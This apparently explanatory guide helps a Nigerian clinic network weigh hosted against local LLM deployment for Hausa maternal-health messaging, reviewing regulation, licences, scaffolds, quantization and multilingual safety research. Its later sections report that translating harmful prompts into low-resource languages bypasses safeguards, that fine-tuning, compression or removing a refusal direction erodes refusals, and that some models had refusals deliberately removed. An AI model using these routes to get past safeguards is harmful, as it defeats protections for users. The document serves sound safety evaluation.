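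Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and that a later paper by Hilton and colleagues includes steps during development, but they find both treatments too thin. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, and noted that developers could adapt it to training decisions. OpenAI also describes some earlier measures in the Astra card, including changes to the training data and to how it graded the model during training. These go beyond release tests, but listing them does not show that they worked.

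According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start.

For a deployer, the dispute affects which evidence still applies in a new setting. Suppose a developer removed dangerous biology from the training data and can show that the model never learned it. That remains true of a downloaded copy, at least until someone teaches the model the missing material, whereas a score that depended on the developer's filters would no longer apply. Earlier evidence doesn't help much with local hazards, though, because even a developer that followed every step in the safety engineer's handbook would be unlikely to consider that people in northern Nigeria might share a phone.

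### What the law lets a deployer ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to share some information with organisations that build on their models, and how much an organisation can expect depends on its legal role. A deployer, in the Act's sense, uses an AI system under its own authority. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of a "downstream provider", which integrates a model into an AI system. A clinic that buys a finished chatbot is only a deployer. If the Nigerian network were in the EU, it would probably be a downstream provider, because it would connect the model to a phone line, write the instructions and offer the service under its own name.

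Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets out the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence;
- the release date, the means of distribution, and the software and hardware it works with;
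- its architecture, its size, and the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate it, and information about the training data.

Safety test results are not on the list. Article 53 requires the developer to document its evaluation results for regulators, who can request them. A customer that wants an unsafe rate for Hausa has to argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without one, and the developer may reply that the figure is a trade secret. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, so the network might get less documentation under Option B.

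Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes as detailed guidance on meeting these obligations. Signatories agree to answer a downstream provider's request within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

Stronger duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include emergency patient triage systems, so a European service that told women whether to go to a clinic at once might well qualify. Under Article 25(4), the provider of such a system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in 2026 the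 EU postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

| Organisation's position | Who owes it information | What it can expect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a service on a general-purpose model in the EU | The model's developer | The contents of Annex XII | August 2025 |
| Provides a high-risk system in the EU | Suppliers of the model and other parts | Information, access and help, by written agreement | December 2027 or August 2028 |
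| Uses someone else's high-risk system in the EU | The system's provider | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known limits | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Serves only people outside the EU | Usually nobody under the Act | Whatever its contract provides | Not applicable |

Punzi and colleagues found that even a large organisation may struggle to get the evidence it needs. They worked with software developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, on a checklist for recruitment systems that use another company's model. The downstream provider is responsible for the final system's compliance, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence. Without that evidence, the organisation using the system may be unable to oversee it properly.

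The Act applies to developers anywhere that place models on the EU market, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. A service for women in northern Nigeria falls outside both categories, so the network probably has no claim under the Act. It can still ask for the Annex XII document, which a developer that sells in Europe should already have and can easily send.

For Option A, the network could put its request in one short email:

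1. Which exact version will answer our messages, and will you tell us before it changes?
2. Did you test that version with the filters that will apply to our account?
3. Do you have results for health questions in Hausa, how many prompts did you use, and who scored the answers?
4. Do your safeguards on biology ever block ordinary medical questions?
5. Are there uses like ours that you advise against or expect customers to test themselves?

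If the developer doesn't answer a question, the network should record the answer as unknown. It should not take silence about Hausa as a sign that nothing went wrong there.

### Who bears the risk

Contracts may give a deployer less than the safety documents seem to offer. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence from 2004. The network would receive the model "as is", with no warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose. The network would be "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work" and would take on the associated risks. OpenAI would not be liable for resulting damage unless the law required it or OpenAI had agreed to it in writing.

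If the network installed gpt-oss and the model told a bleeding woman to wait until morning, the licence would leave the network responsible for that advice. OpenAI's test results do not change that, because publishing a score does not guarantee it. The licence does let a company that redistributes the model offer a warranty and charge for it. A small deployer might do better to pay such a company than to download the model directly, if the warranty covers wrong answers as well as broken software.

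A hosted service has its own contract, and the network should read it alongside the system card to see whether the developer promises anything about the accuracy of answers, caps what it would pay for harm, forbids medical uses, or requires a person to check each answer before a patient sees it. A requirement for human checks would rule out the service as planned, since no nurse would read the replies first.

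### A translation tool for emergency calls

An emergency call centre in Ohio shows what can happen when a buyer has almost none of this information. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a service that lets people text 911, the emergency number, in their own language. A dispatcher reads the English version and replies. The software company that supplies the service advertises that it supports 55 languages and uses Microsoft's Azure platform for translation.

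Downing is a social worker whose team helps immigrants and refugees who have survived crimes, and she wanted to know what to tell them about the service. None of the press coverage included the list of languages, so she and her co-authors had to contact the call centre to get it. Some of the county's most widely spoken languages were not on it. The software company had given the centre's staff no evaluation data, and the staff said that Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data. After repeated attempts to find out how the system worked, Downing and her co-authors were still not certain.

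In the EU's terms, the software company would be a downstream provider and the call centre a deployer. Information had to pass from Microsoft through the software company to the call centre, and very little of it arrived. Nobody was measuring whether the tool met its stated aim of faster responses, and no human translator checked its output, even afterwards.

In September 2025 the authors visited the centre with two of Downing's colleagues, a native Arabic speaker and a native Nepali speaker. Each brought phrases from real text messages, with misspellings, dialect and slang. The system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, which people rarely use for texting. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali speaker was not sure how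 to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the characters he needed.

With two testers and one session, Court and colleagues could not estimate how often the translations fail. But the system cannot read the script that most local Nepali speakers use, which is a problem whatever the error rate. The claim to support Nepali could be correct for the text that someone tested and still be of little use to those speakers.

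People can also call the centre, which prefers voice calls and provides human interpreters. It used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. But the text service exists partly for people who cannot safely speak aloud. Someone who texts in Nepali is not told that software is translating the message and cannot see the translation or the language the software detected, so they cannot correct a mistake.

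## Checking changes to the model, software and hardware

Like the emergency text service in Ohio, a clinic's phone service would be a chain of parts from different companies. The developer has usually tested only the model, so the clinic network needs to write down the exact model version, instructions, filters, tools, settings and numerical precision it will use. It can then mark each difference from what the developer tested. The technician can do most of this by reading settings, file names and contracts, without running any tests.

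The technician can start by identifying the original model version, since changes can only be found by comparison with it. The technician can next check the instructions, filters and scaffold around the model, and then whether anyone has altered the model itself by training it further or storing it at lower precision. The last checks cover speech and translation software and what happens when the connection fails.

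### Which version is running

For a hosted model, the technician should look up the model name in the service's settings. Some names refer to one fixed version and often include a date, while others refer to whatever version is current. The developer's documentation should explain which kind the name is, but *Silent Updates* found that it may not link the name to a particular safety report. The network's software should also store the model name returned with each answer.

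Even researchers can test the wrong version of a model. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

The company that delivers the model can also affect its answers. Gringras reached Gemini 3 Pro through two of Google's own services and through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. OpenRouter limited multiple-choice answers to 1,024 tokens, and the scoring program could not read 3.0% of them, compared with 0.6% of the answers that came through Google's services. A limit like this could cut off a reply about bleeding before it tells the woman to go to a clinic, so the technician should look up the limit along with the version.

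A downloaded model does not change by itself, but the technician still has to check which file it is. Developers often publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and a matching checksum shows that the download is identical to the original. A compressed copy has different contents, so its checksum will not match the original's. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that third parties often make the 4-bit copies that people run on laptops and phones. The technician needs to know who made a compressed copy, from which version of the model and with what software.

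### System instructions

Before each patient's message, the service sends the model system instructions, which might describe its role and list subjects to avoid. The network writes these itself, but it has to find out which instructions the developer used in its tests. Those instructions may be in the system card or in published test code.

The wording of the instructions can have a large effect. Gringras gave six models 300 questions from BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, and varied how strongly the instructions told them to look for bias. With the strongest wording, accuracy fell in every model, from a drop of 2.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. Models tended to say that the answer could not be determined even when the passage contained it.

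An instruction never to diagnose might have a similar effect at the clinics if it made the model reluctant to tell a bleeding woman that she needs help now. The network should therefore check the safety instructions it adds as carefully as its other instructions.

### Filters and other protections

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training but loses the protections that belong to the developer's service: filters, age checks, bans, monitoring and repairs.

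The technician can find out which filters still apply by asking whose computers run the model. If they are the developer's, its documentation should list the default filters and any that customers can switch off. If they are the network's, the only filters are those the technician has installed.

Many cloud companies host open-weight models, and they may add their own filters or leave filtering to the customer. The network has to ask the host which it does, because the developer's safety documents do not cover the host's service.

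Losing a filter for questions about biological weapons would hardly affect a clinic. But a filter that detects messages about suicide or domestic violence might have helped a patient, so the network would need to replace it.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that developers are less likely to oversee changes to an open model, and that organisations can weaken a model's safeguards without realising it. They also think that an organisation holding the model's weights may be better equipped than a customer of a hosted service to find and reduce the risks of its own changes. The clinic network would have the access to do this, but one technician may not have the skill or the time.

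### Scaffolds

A simple service sends the patient's message to the model once and passes on the answer, while others use a scaffold that calls the model several times. Gringras tested how much scaffolds change safety scores on the February 2026 versions of six leading models. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored runs.

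| Set-up | How it works | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second call reviews the answer, and the model may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the task, answers each part separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

ReAct and the critic stayed within 2 percentage points of direct use, the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating two set-ups as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The fall was 5.6 points when Claude Opus 4.6, which had helped to build the test software, was excluded.

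Individual models differed greatly from the averages. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change was 0.4 points, so a clinic that knew only the average would have known almost nothing about the effect on either model.

Much of the fall in scores under map-reduce comes from the question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split a question, the calls handling the parts usually did not receive the answer options. Gringras recorded the inputs to 423 of these calls and found options in only eight, although half of the original questions had them. The final call received the whole question again and had to turn the partial answers into a choice.

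In a further test, Gringras put the options back into every call and told the model to consider them. Five models answered 200 questions each. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce plus the options. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 176, 146 and 158, while Llama 4 did not recover. Across the five models, the two changes together recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, or about 60%, and some of that may be due to the added instruction rather than the options.

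In a separate experiment, five models answered the same questions with and without answer options. Scores on the three safety benchmarks were about 5 to 20 points higher without options. On sycophancy, they rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers while a language model graded the open ones, so the gap may reflect the scoring as well as the models' behaviour. Still, removing the options did not by itself lower safety scores. The problem with map-reduce is more likely that some calls answered an open question and the last call had to match their answers to a list of options those calls had never seen.

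The 7.3-point fall therefore applies to anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold, but it is a poor forecast for the clinics, because their patients don't send answer options. The network still can't assume that the scaffold would have no effect, because splitting a message can lose other things. For example, a woman late in pregnancy might mention a headache in one sentence and blurred vision in another. Together these are warning signs, but if each call to the model includes only one of them, the model might treat both as minor.

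On bias questions where the passage contained the answer, the critic did worse than its average, lowering accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. A critic at the clinics could make replies vaguer in the same way.

The network can check its own scaffold without a benchmark. The technician can follow one message through the software, count the calls to the model and read the text each call receives. If every call receives the patient's whole message, the kind of loss that Gringras found under map-reduce is much less likely.

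### Further training

A supplier might train the developer's model further on medical questions or on conversations in Hausa before offering it to the network. The developer's results would then describe the model as it was before that training.

On public model libraries, a model's page usually names the original model and describes the extra training, but some pages don't mention safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reviewed pages on Hugging Face, one such library, and selected models with and without safety notes. It also included models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. A commercial supplier may have no public page, so the network should ask whether anyone has trained the model since the developer tested it.

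Training a model on harmless material can still make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) trained five models on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. The average rate of harmful responses rose by 7.7 percentage points, but the effect varied widely. After training to classify the sentiment of film reviews, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful responses to 62% of the prompts in one test, up from 34%. The rates for GLM-4-9B never changed by more than about seven percentage points.

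*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), from Canada's National Research Council, reports less damage. The team trained four models on harmless material such as school mathematics and science questions, then tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful responses generally became more common early in training and rarer later. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), became more harmful on average.

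They also found a fault in the scoring. Models trained to answer with a single letter or word answered harmful requests the same way, and the model judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Wang and colleagues used a different judge, but their tasks also had short, fixed answers, so some of the rise they measured may come from the same fault.

The network should not assume that a model with medical training is safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports no significant overall safety benefit from such training. UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it was based on, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

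### Numerical precision

The technician can usually read the precision of a downloaded model from its file name. In one common naming scheme, Q8 means about 8 bits per number and Q4 means about 4, and the letters that follow show the rounding method. AWQ and GPTQ are other rounding methods. Companies that host open-weight models may also lower the precision to save money, so the network should ask them what precision they use.

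People who run compressed copies of a model often check only that the answers are still good. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this check on 51 combinations of model and precision from six models. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers rose or fell by no more than 2 percentage points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose quality score rose by 8 points after compression while its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

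The rounding method mattered as well as the number of bits. Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, both at 4 bits. None was among the six copies in the Q4_K_M format, which also uses about 4 bits, though one of those six failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

The study tested only models with up to about 7 billion parameters, used only English prompts, and relied on language models to judge the responses. A second model judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 responses, and all nine cases remained under its labels, but no person checked the labels. The size of the fall also depends on the measure. The largest was 57 points, not 68, when calculated from the first judge's labels.

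Estimates of such losses can shrink when researchers use human labels to correct automatic scoring. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. When they searched the responses for typical refusal words, 4-bit copies seemed to refuse 4.7 percentage points less often than the originals. After using two people's labels to correct for errors in the automatic scoring, they estimated that harmful answers had risen by 2.6 percentage points.

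Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. On one set of adversarial prompts, the copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of requests and the original with 45.0%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. On a different test, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful responses to 24.2% of prompts, compared with 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change on either test. Kadadekar had found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 percentage points less often after compression, using other prompts and the AWQ method.

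Kaya then tested whether random errors as large as the rounding errors would have the same effects. On average, they changed behaviour very little, whereas scaling the real rounding errors up or down changed the effects roughly in proportion. The effects therefore depend on exactly how the software rounded a particular model, so a good result for one 4-bit copy is weak evidence about another.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at different precisions. On multiple-choice medical tests, 8-bit copies lost at most 1.9% of their original scores. The effect of 4-bit precision varied by model and task. On HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.494 to 0.380. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score barely changed, but its score on conversations about emergencies fell from 0.289 to 0.212. A pregnancy service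 would worry most about this last drop, but the evidence for it is weak because there were only 19 such conversations and each model graded its own answers.

Two other settings are easy to miss. Some software also lowers the precision of the KV cache, the model's working memory of a conversation. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Gemma-2-9B refused 73% of harmful requests both at full precision and with a 4-bit cache, but only 13% with a 2-bit cache. Abbas and colleagues found that with one 8-bit method, an answer could change depending on which other messages the computer was processing at the same time, so the clinics could get different answers at busy times than at quiet ones.

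### Speech and translation

The network plans to start with text but might later accept voice messages from women who cannot read. Speech-recognition software would then transcribe each message for the model. If the transcript were wrong, the model might give a sensible answer to something the woman never said.

Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested speech recognition software for a health app in three Ghanaian languages, Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. On health recordings, systems built for each language had error rates of 56% to 64%. A small version of Gemma 4, a general model that also accepts speech, had rates of 93% to 98%. Each figure comes from only 50 clips. Error rates this high would leave little of a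 patient's message usable, though Moore and colleagues call Gemma 4 competitive.

Word error rates can overstate the damage to a transcript, because one wrong letter or tone mark makes the whole word count as an error. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a word error rate of 79% for Yoruba but a character error rate of only 31%. A language model may be able to guess many of the misspelt words, but guessing is risky when the word is a drug or a dose. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) warns that transcription errors can alter medication names, units and quantities. *WER is Unaware* (2025) uses a more practical measure, asking people whether each mistake would change their understanding of the patient's condition.

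The choice of test recordings also affects the measured error rate. Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) report in *Nufo* a word error rate of 38% on a general Ewe benchmark, against 64% for the Ewe system on health recordings. The two figures come from different systems, so the subject matter may explain only part of the gap. A supplier who accurately quoted the lower figure could still mislead a clinic about how many errors to expect on health recordings.

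User ratings can't replace these checks, because people who ask a medical question often can't tell whether the answer is right or whether the software recognized their words correctly. Moore and colleagues had 50 people try the health app, which used other speech models, and the participants gave a thumbs-up to all 26 health answers they rated.

The network can ask a supplier whether it has tested its service on Hausa speech, what the speakers talked about and how many errors it found. It should also ask whether the service sends the transcript back for the woman to correct. If the service translates messages into English before the model reads them, the same questions apply to the translation.

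### When the connection fails

The technician can read the software's code, or ask whoever wrote it, to find out what happens if the model doesn't respond within a minute or so. The service might return nothing, send an error message in English, keep retrying for hours or switch to a smaller backup model.

A missing reply is dangerous if a woman is waiting for it before she decides whether to travel. A late reply can also do harm, because advice to rest that suited her first message might arrive just after she has written again to say that she is bleeding. A backup model is a different system, so the network would have to repeat all the earlier checks for it.

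A safer arrangement is to send a fixed message in Hausa, written by the nurses, whenever the model fails to answer. It could list the symptoms that mean a woman should go to a clinic at once. The software should also discard answers that arrive too late and alert someone at the network.

### The two options compared

| Check | Option A: hosted model | Option B: 4-bit copy in the office |
|---|---|---|
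| Version | May change unless the name refers to a fixed version | Fixed, but the network must know who made the copy |
| System instructions | The network's own | The network's own |
| Filters | The developer's, if they cover the network's account | Only those the technician installs |
| Scaffold | Simple if each message goes to the model whole | The same |
| Further training | Any training would come from the developer | None, if the copy comes from the developer's original |
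| Precision | The developer's choice | Probably lower than in the developer's tests |
| Speech and translation | Whatever the network adds | The same, and it must also work offline |
| Connection | Fails if the internet or the developer's service does | Fails if the office loses power or the computer breaks |

Both options still depend on the mobile network to carry the messages. The instructions, scaffold and speech software also pose much the same problem under either option, and the network can limit their effect by keeping the first version of the service simple.

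The main uncertainties under Option A are the version and the filters, and the developer can settle both by email. Under Option B, the network has to replace the missing filters, and it cannot tell from documents whether compression changed the model's behaviour. An 8-bit copy would probably reduce that risk if the office computer has enough memory for it. The network could also choose a model that its developer released at low precision, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has most of its numbers stored at about 4 bits.

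If the technician makes or downloads any other 4-bit copy, someone needs to compare it with the original on the same prompts. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that research on compression and safety has mostly used English, so published comparisons may not show whether the copy matches the original in Hausa.

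## Checking the language

The network can avoid some software differences by choosing its settings well, but its patients will still write in Hausa. Developers do most of their safety training and testing in English, and early studies of other languages gave deployers good reason to worry.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies of safeguards in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak them. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into such languages. GPT-4's safeguards failed on under 1% of the prompts in English and 79% after translation. Deng and colleagues then built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource ones to draw out harmful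 content, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards.

### Has the gap closed?

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated MultiJail with 13 models, ten from 2025 and three older, and collected 81,900 responses. The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

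The two rates were within 1.5 percentage points of each other for nine of the 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Several models did very slightly better in the low-resource languages. The gap was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5-7.8B and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B.

The write-up has some errors. It puts every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within 1 point but lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8. It marks the gap for Mistral Large 3 as statistically significant but not the larger gaps for EXAONE and Llama.

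It also gives a p-value of 0.24 for the overall gap, meaning that a difference this large would occur about a quarter of the time if the two groups of languages were equally safe. The two groups contain roughly 57,000 responses, and if these were independent, the p-value would be far below one in a million. A value near 0.24 is about what 2,200 responses would give, which is how many a single model produces by answering every prompt once in each of those seven languages. The responses aren't fully independent, because the same 315 prompts recur for every model, so the correct value is probably somewhere in between.

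None of these errors changes the gaps measured for individual models, and a deployer needs the gap for the model it will use, not the average across 13 models. A gap near zero means only that the model fails about equally often in both groups, not that it is safe.

### Models that do worse in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some models were least safe in English. They tested 16 hosted models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every MultiJail prompt ten times, giving 1.9 million responses.

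A raw unsafe rate mixes up several causes of failure. The model may be unsafe in general, the language may be hard, or a particular prompt may have changed in translation. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which examiners developed to distinguish a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Their formula for the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

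P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The other terms are:

- θ_j, the model's general safety;
- δ_jL, how much safer or less safe that model is in language L than in English;
- β_i, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English;
- γ_L, how much harder the language is for all models;
- τ_iL, any extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language;
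- α_i, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. In Swahili, with δ at −0.3, γ at 0.2 and τ at 0, it is σ(1.5), or 82%. If the translator got one prompt wrong, giving it a τ of 2, the chance of a safe response to that prompt falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%.

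The data alone cannot determine all these terms. Raising γ by 1 and lowering every τ by 1 would give the same predictions, so a hard language could not be told apart from a set of hard prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behave similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most of the other τ values are small.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. Many of these 22 share a model. Sixteen are versions of four Grok models, four are one DeepSeek model at different settings, and two are from the Claude family. When the team counted each model once, the proportion was similar (six of 16). GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older studies.

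The result also depends partly on the test. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but these included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than on the first set. A deployer therefore can't rely on a model family to behave the same way on every test.

A model might seem safer in Bengali only because it does not understand Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by having another model flag responses that showed Grok had not understood the language. It flagged about 2% of the responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. With those removed, the unsafe rate was 22.3% in English and between 12.5% and 16.1% in the other three languages.

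This rules out a crude failure to read the language, but the check could miss a subtler one. Under its instructions, any refusal, or any answer that engaged with the content at all, counted as understanding. A model that recognized one alarming word and refused would pass, as would one that half understood the request and answered vaguely, but neither would be much use to a clinic.

### Small models still fail more often

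The network could not run a Grok or GPT model on its office computer. Evidence on models closer to Option B is much less encouraging.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Refusal rates also differed widely between models. In Swahili, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B 38.6% and Qwen2.5-7B 22.9%.

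*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller gap for the same Llama model. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 (9.3%) to 375 prompts translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The researchers had started with 100 prompts but set aside a group about copyrighted text, because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. Including that group would have made English look less safe for a reason unrelated to safety.

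Welo Data, which sells data services to AI developers, covers harmful prompts in 79 languages in a broader survey, *Global Security Blind Spots*. The survey found that models that looked well aligned in English frequently gave unsafe responses in low-resource languages. In many cases, translation alone was enough to get past the safeguards.

Cases in which translation defeats the safeguards show that a safe answer in English does not guarantee a safe answer in another language, but they do not by themselves show that English is safer overall. A model that gave unsafe responses to a separate random 20% of prompts in each language would be equally safe in English and Swahili, yet 20% of the prompts it answered safely in English would still fail in Swahili. To measure the difference in safety between the two languages, researchers also have to count the prompts that fail in English but not in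 Swahili.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers try to explain the gap by measuring what happens inside a model as it reads a prompt. Each layer of the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a "refusal direction", researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations at one layer at the end of each prompt. They average the activations for each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction that points from harmless to harmful, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along it.

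Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used this method on Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset called LoDNA by translating English test prompts, having native speakers correct the translations, and then writing a second, localised version of each one. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they calculated an arrow for English and another for each African language, and measured how much of the English arrow the other one recovers:

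retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A share of 100% would mean harmful and harmless prompts in a language are as far apart along the English arrow as they are in English. At 0% the arrow would not separate them on average, and a negative share would mean the harmful prompts lie slightly towards the harmless end. For Hausa the share was between −3.7% and 1.0% across Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5. The one clear exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training does not reliably reach these languages.

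Aziz and colleagues used a similar method but reached a different conclusion. Their arrow, from ten high-resource languages, still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in every low-resource language they tried. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. But the scores were lower overall, so fewer prompts reached the level at which the model usually refuses. They conclude that these models often detect the harm but don't refuse.

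Both studies cover Swahili and Amharic, and both include Llama and Qwen2.5 models of about the same size. They used different prompts, built their arrows from different languages and read some models at different layers. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence than Oppong and colleagues that their direction affects refusals, because they tested the effect of removing and adding it. When they removed it from the activations, refusals in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages. Oppong and colleagues only observed the activations, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

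A deployer should still give either kind of measurement less weight than a test of what the model writes. Aziz and colleagues found languages where the arrow separated the prompts well but the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful ones, so a model can have a reassuring internal score and still behave dangerously. An alarming score might also mislead, since a model could refuse in a way that the English arrow does not capture. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that software that splits African words into many small fragments can also distort the activations.

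The team looked for signs of refusal by calculating how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal phrase. In Hausa, the average probability was 3.6% for translated prompts and 4.0% for localised ones. These figures don't measure how often the models refused, because a model can decline in other words or in another language. The team avoided using a model to score full answers because they considered that unreliable in these languages, but native speakers read some of the answers. In one case, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so a failure to understand the language can't explain its compliance.

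### Why the results differ

Four of the studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model cannot explain the differences among their results.

| Study | What it measured | Result for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Refusals of harmful prompts | 83.5% in high-resource languages, 32.5% in low-resource ones |
| Lee and colleagues | Unsafe rate on MultiJail | 17.4 points higher in low-resource languages |
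| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Unsafe responses to translated prompts | 0% in English, 9.3% in five other languages |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* | Refusals of adversarial prompts | 27.8 points higher in Bengali than in English |

Part of the explanation is the metric. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, separates the share of prompts a model refuses from the share of its remaining responses that are harmful. The unsafe rate depends on both:

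unsafe rate = (1 − refusal rate) × harmful share of the remaining responses

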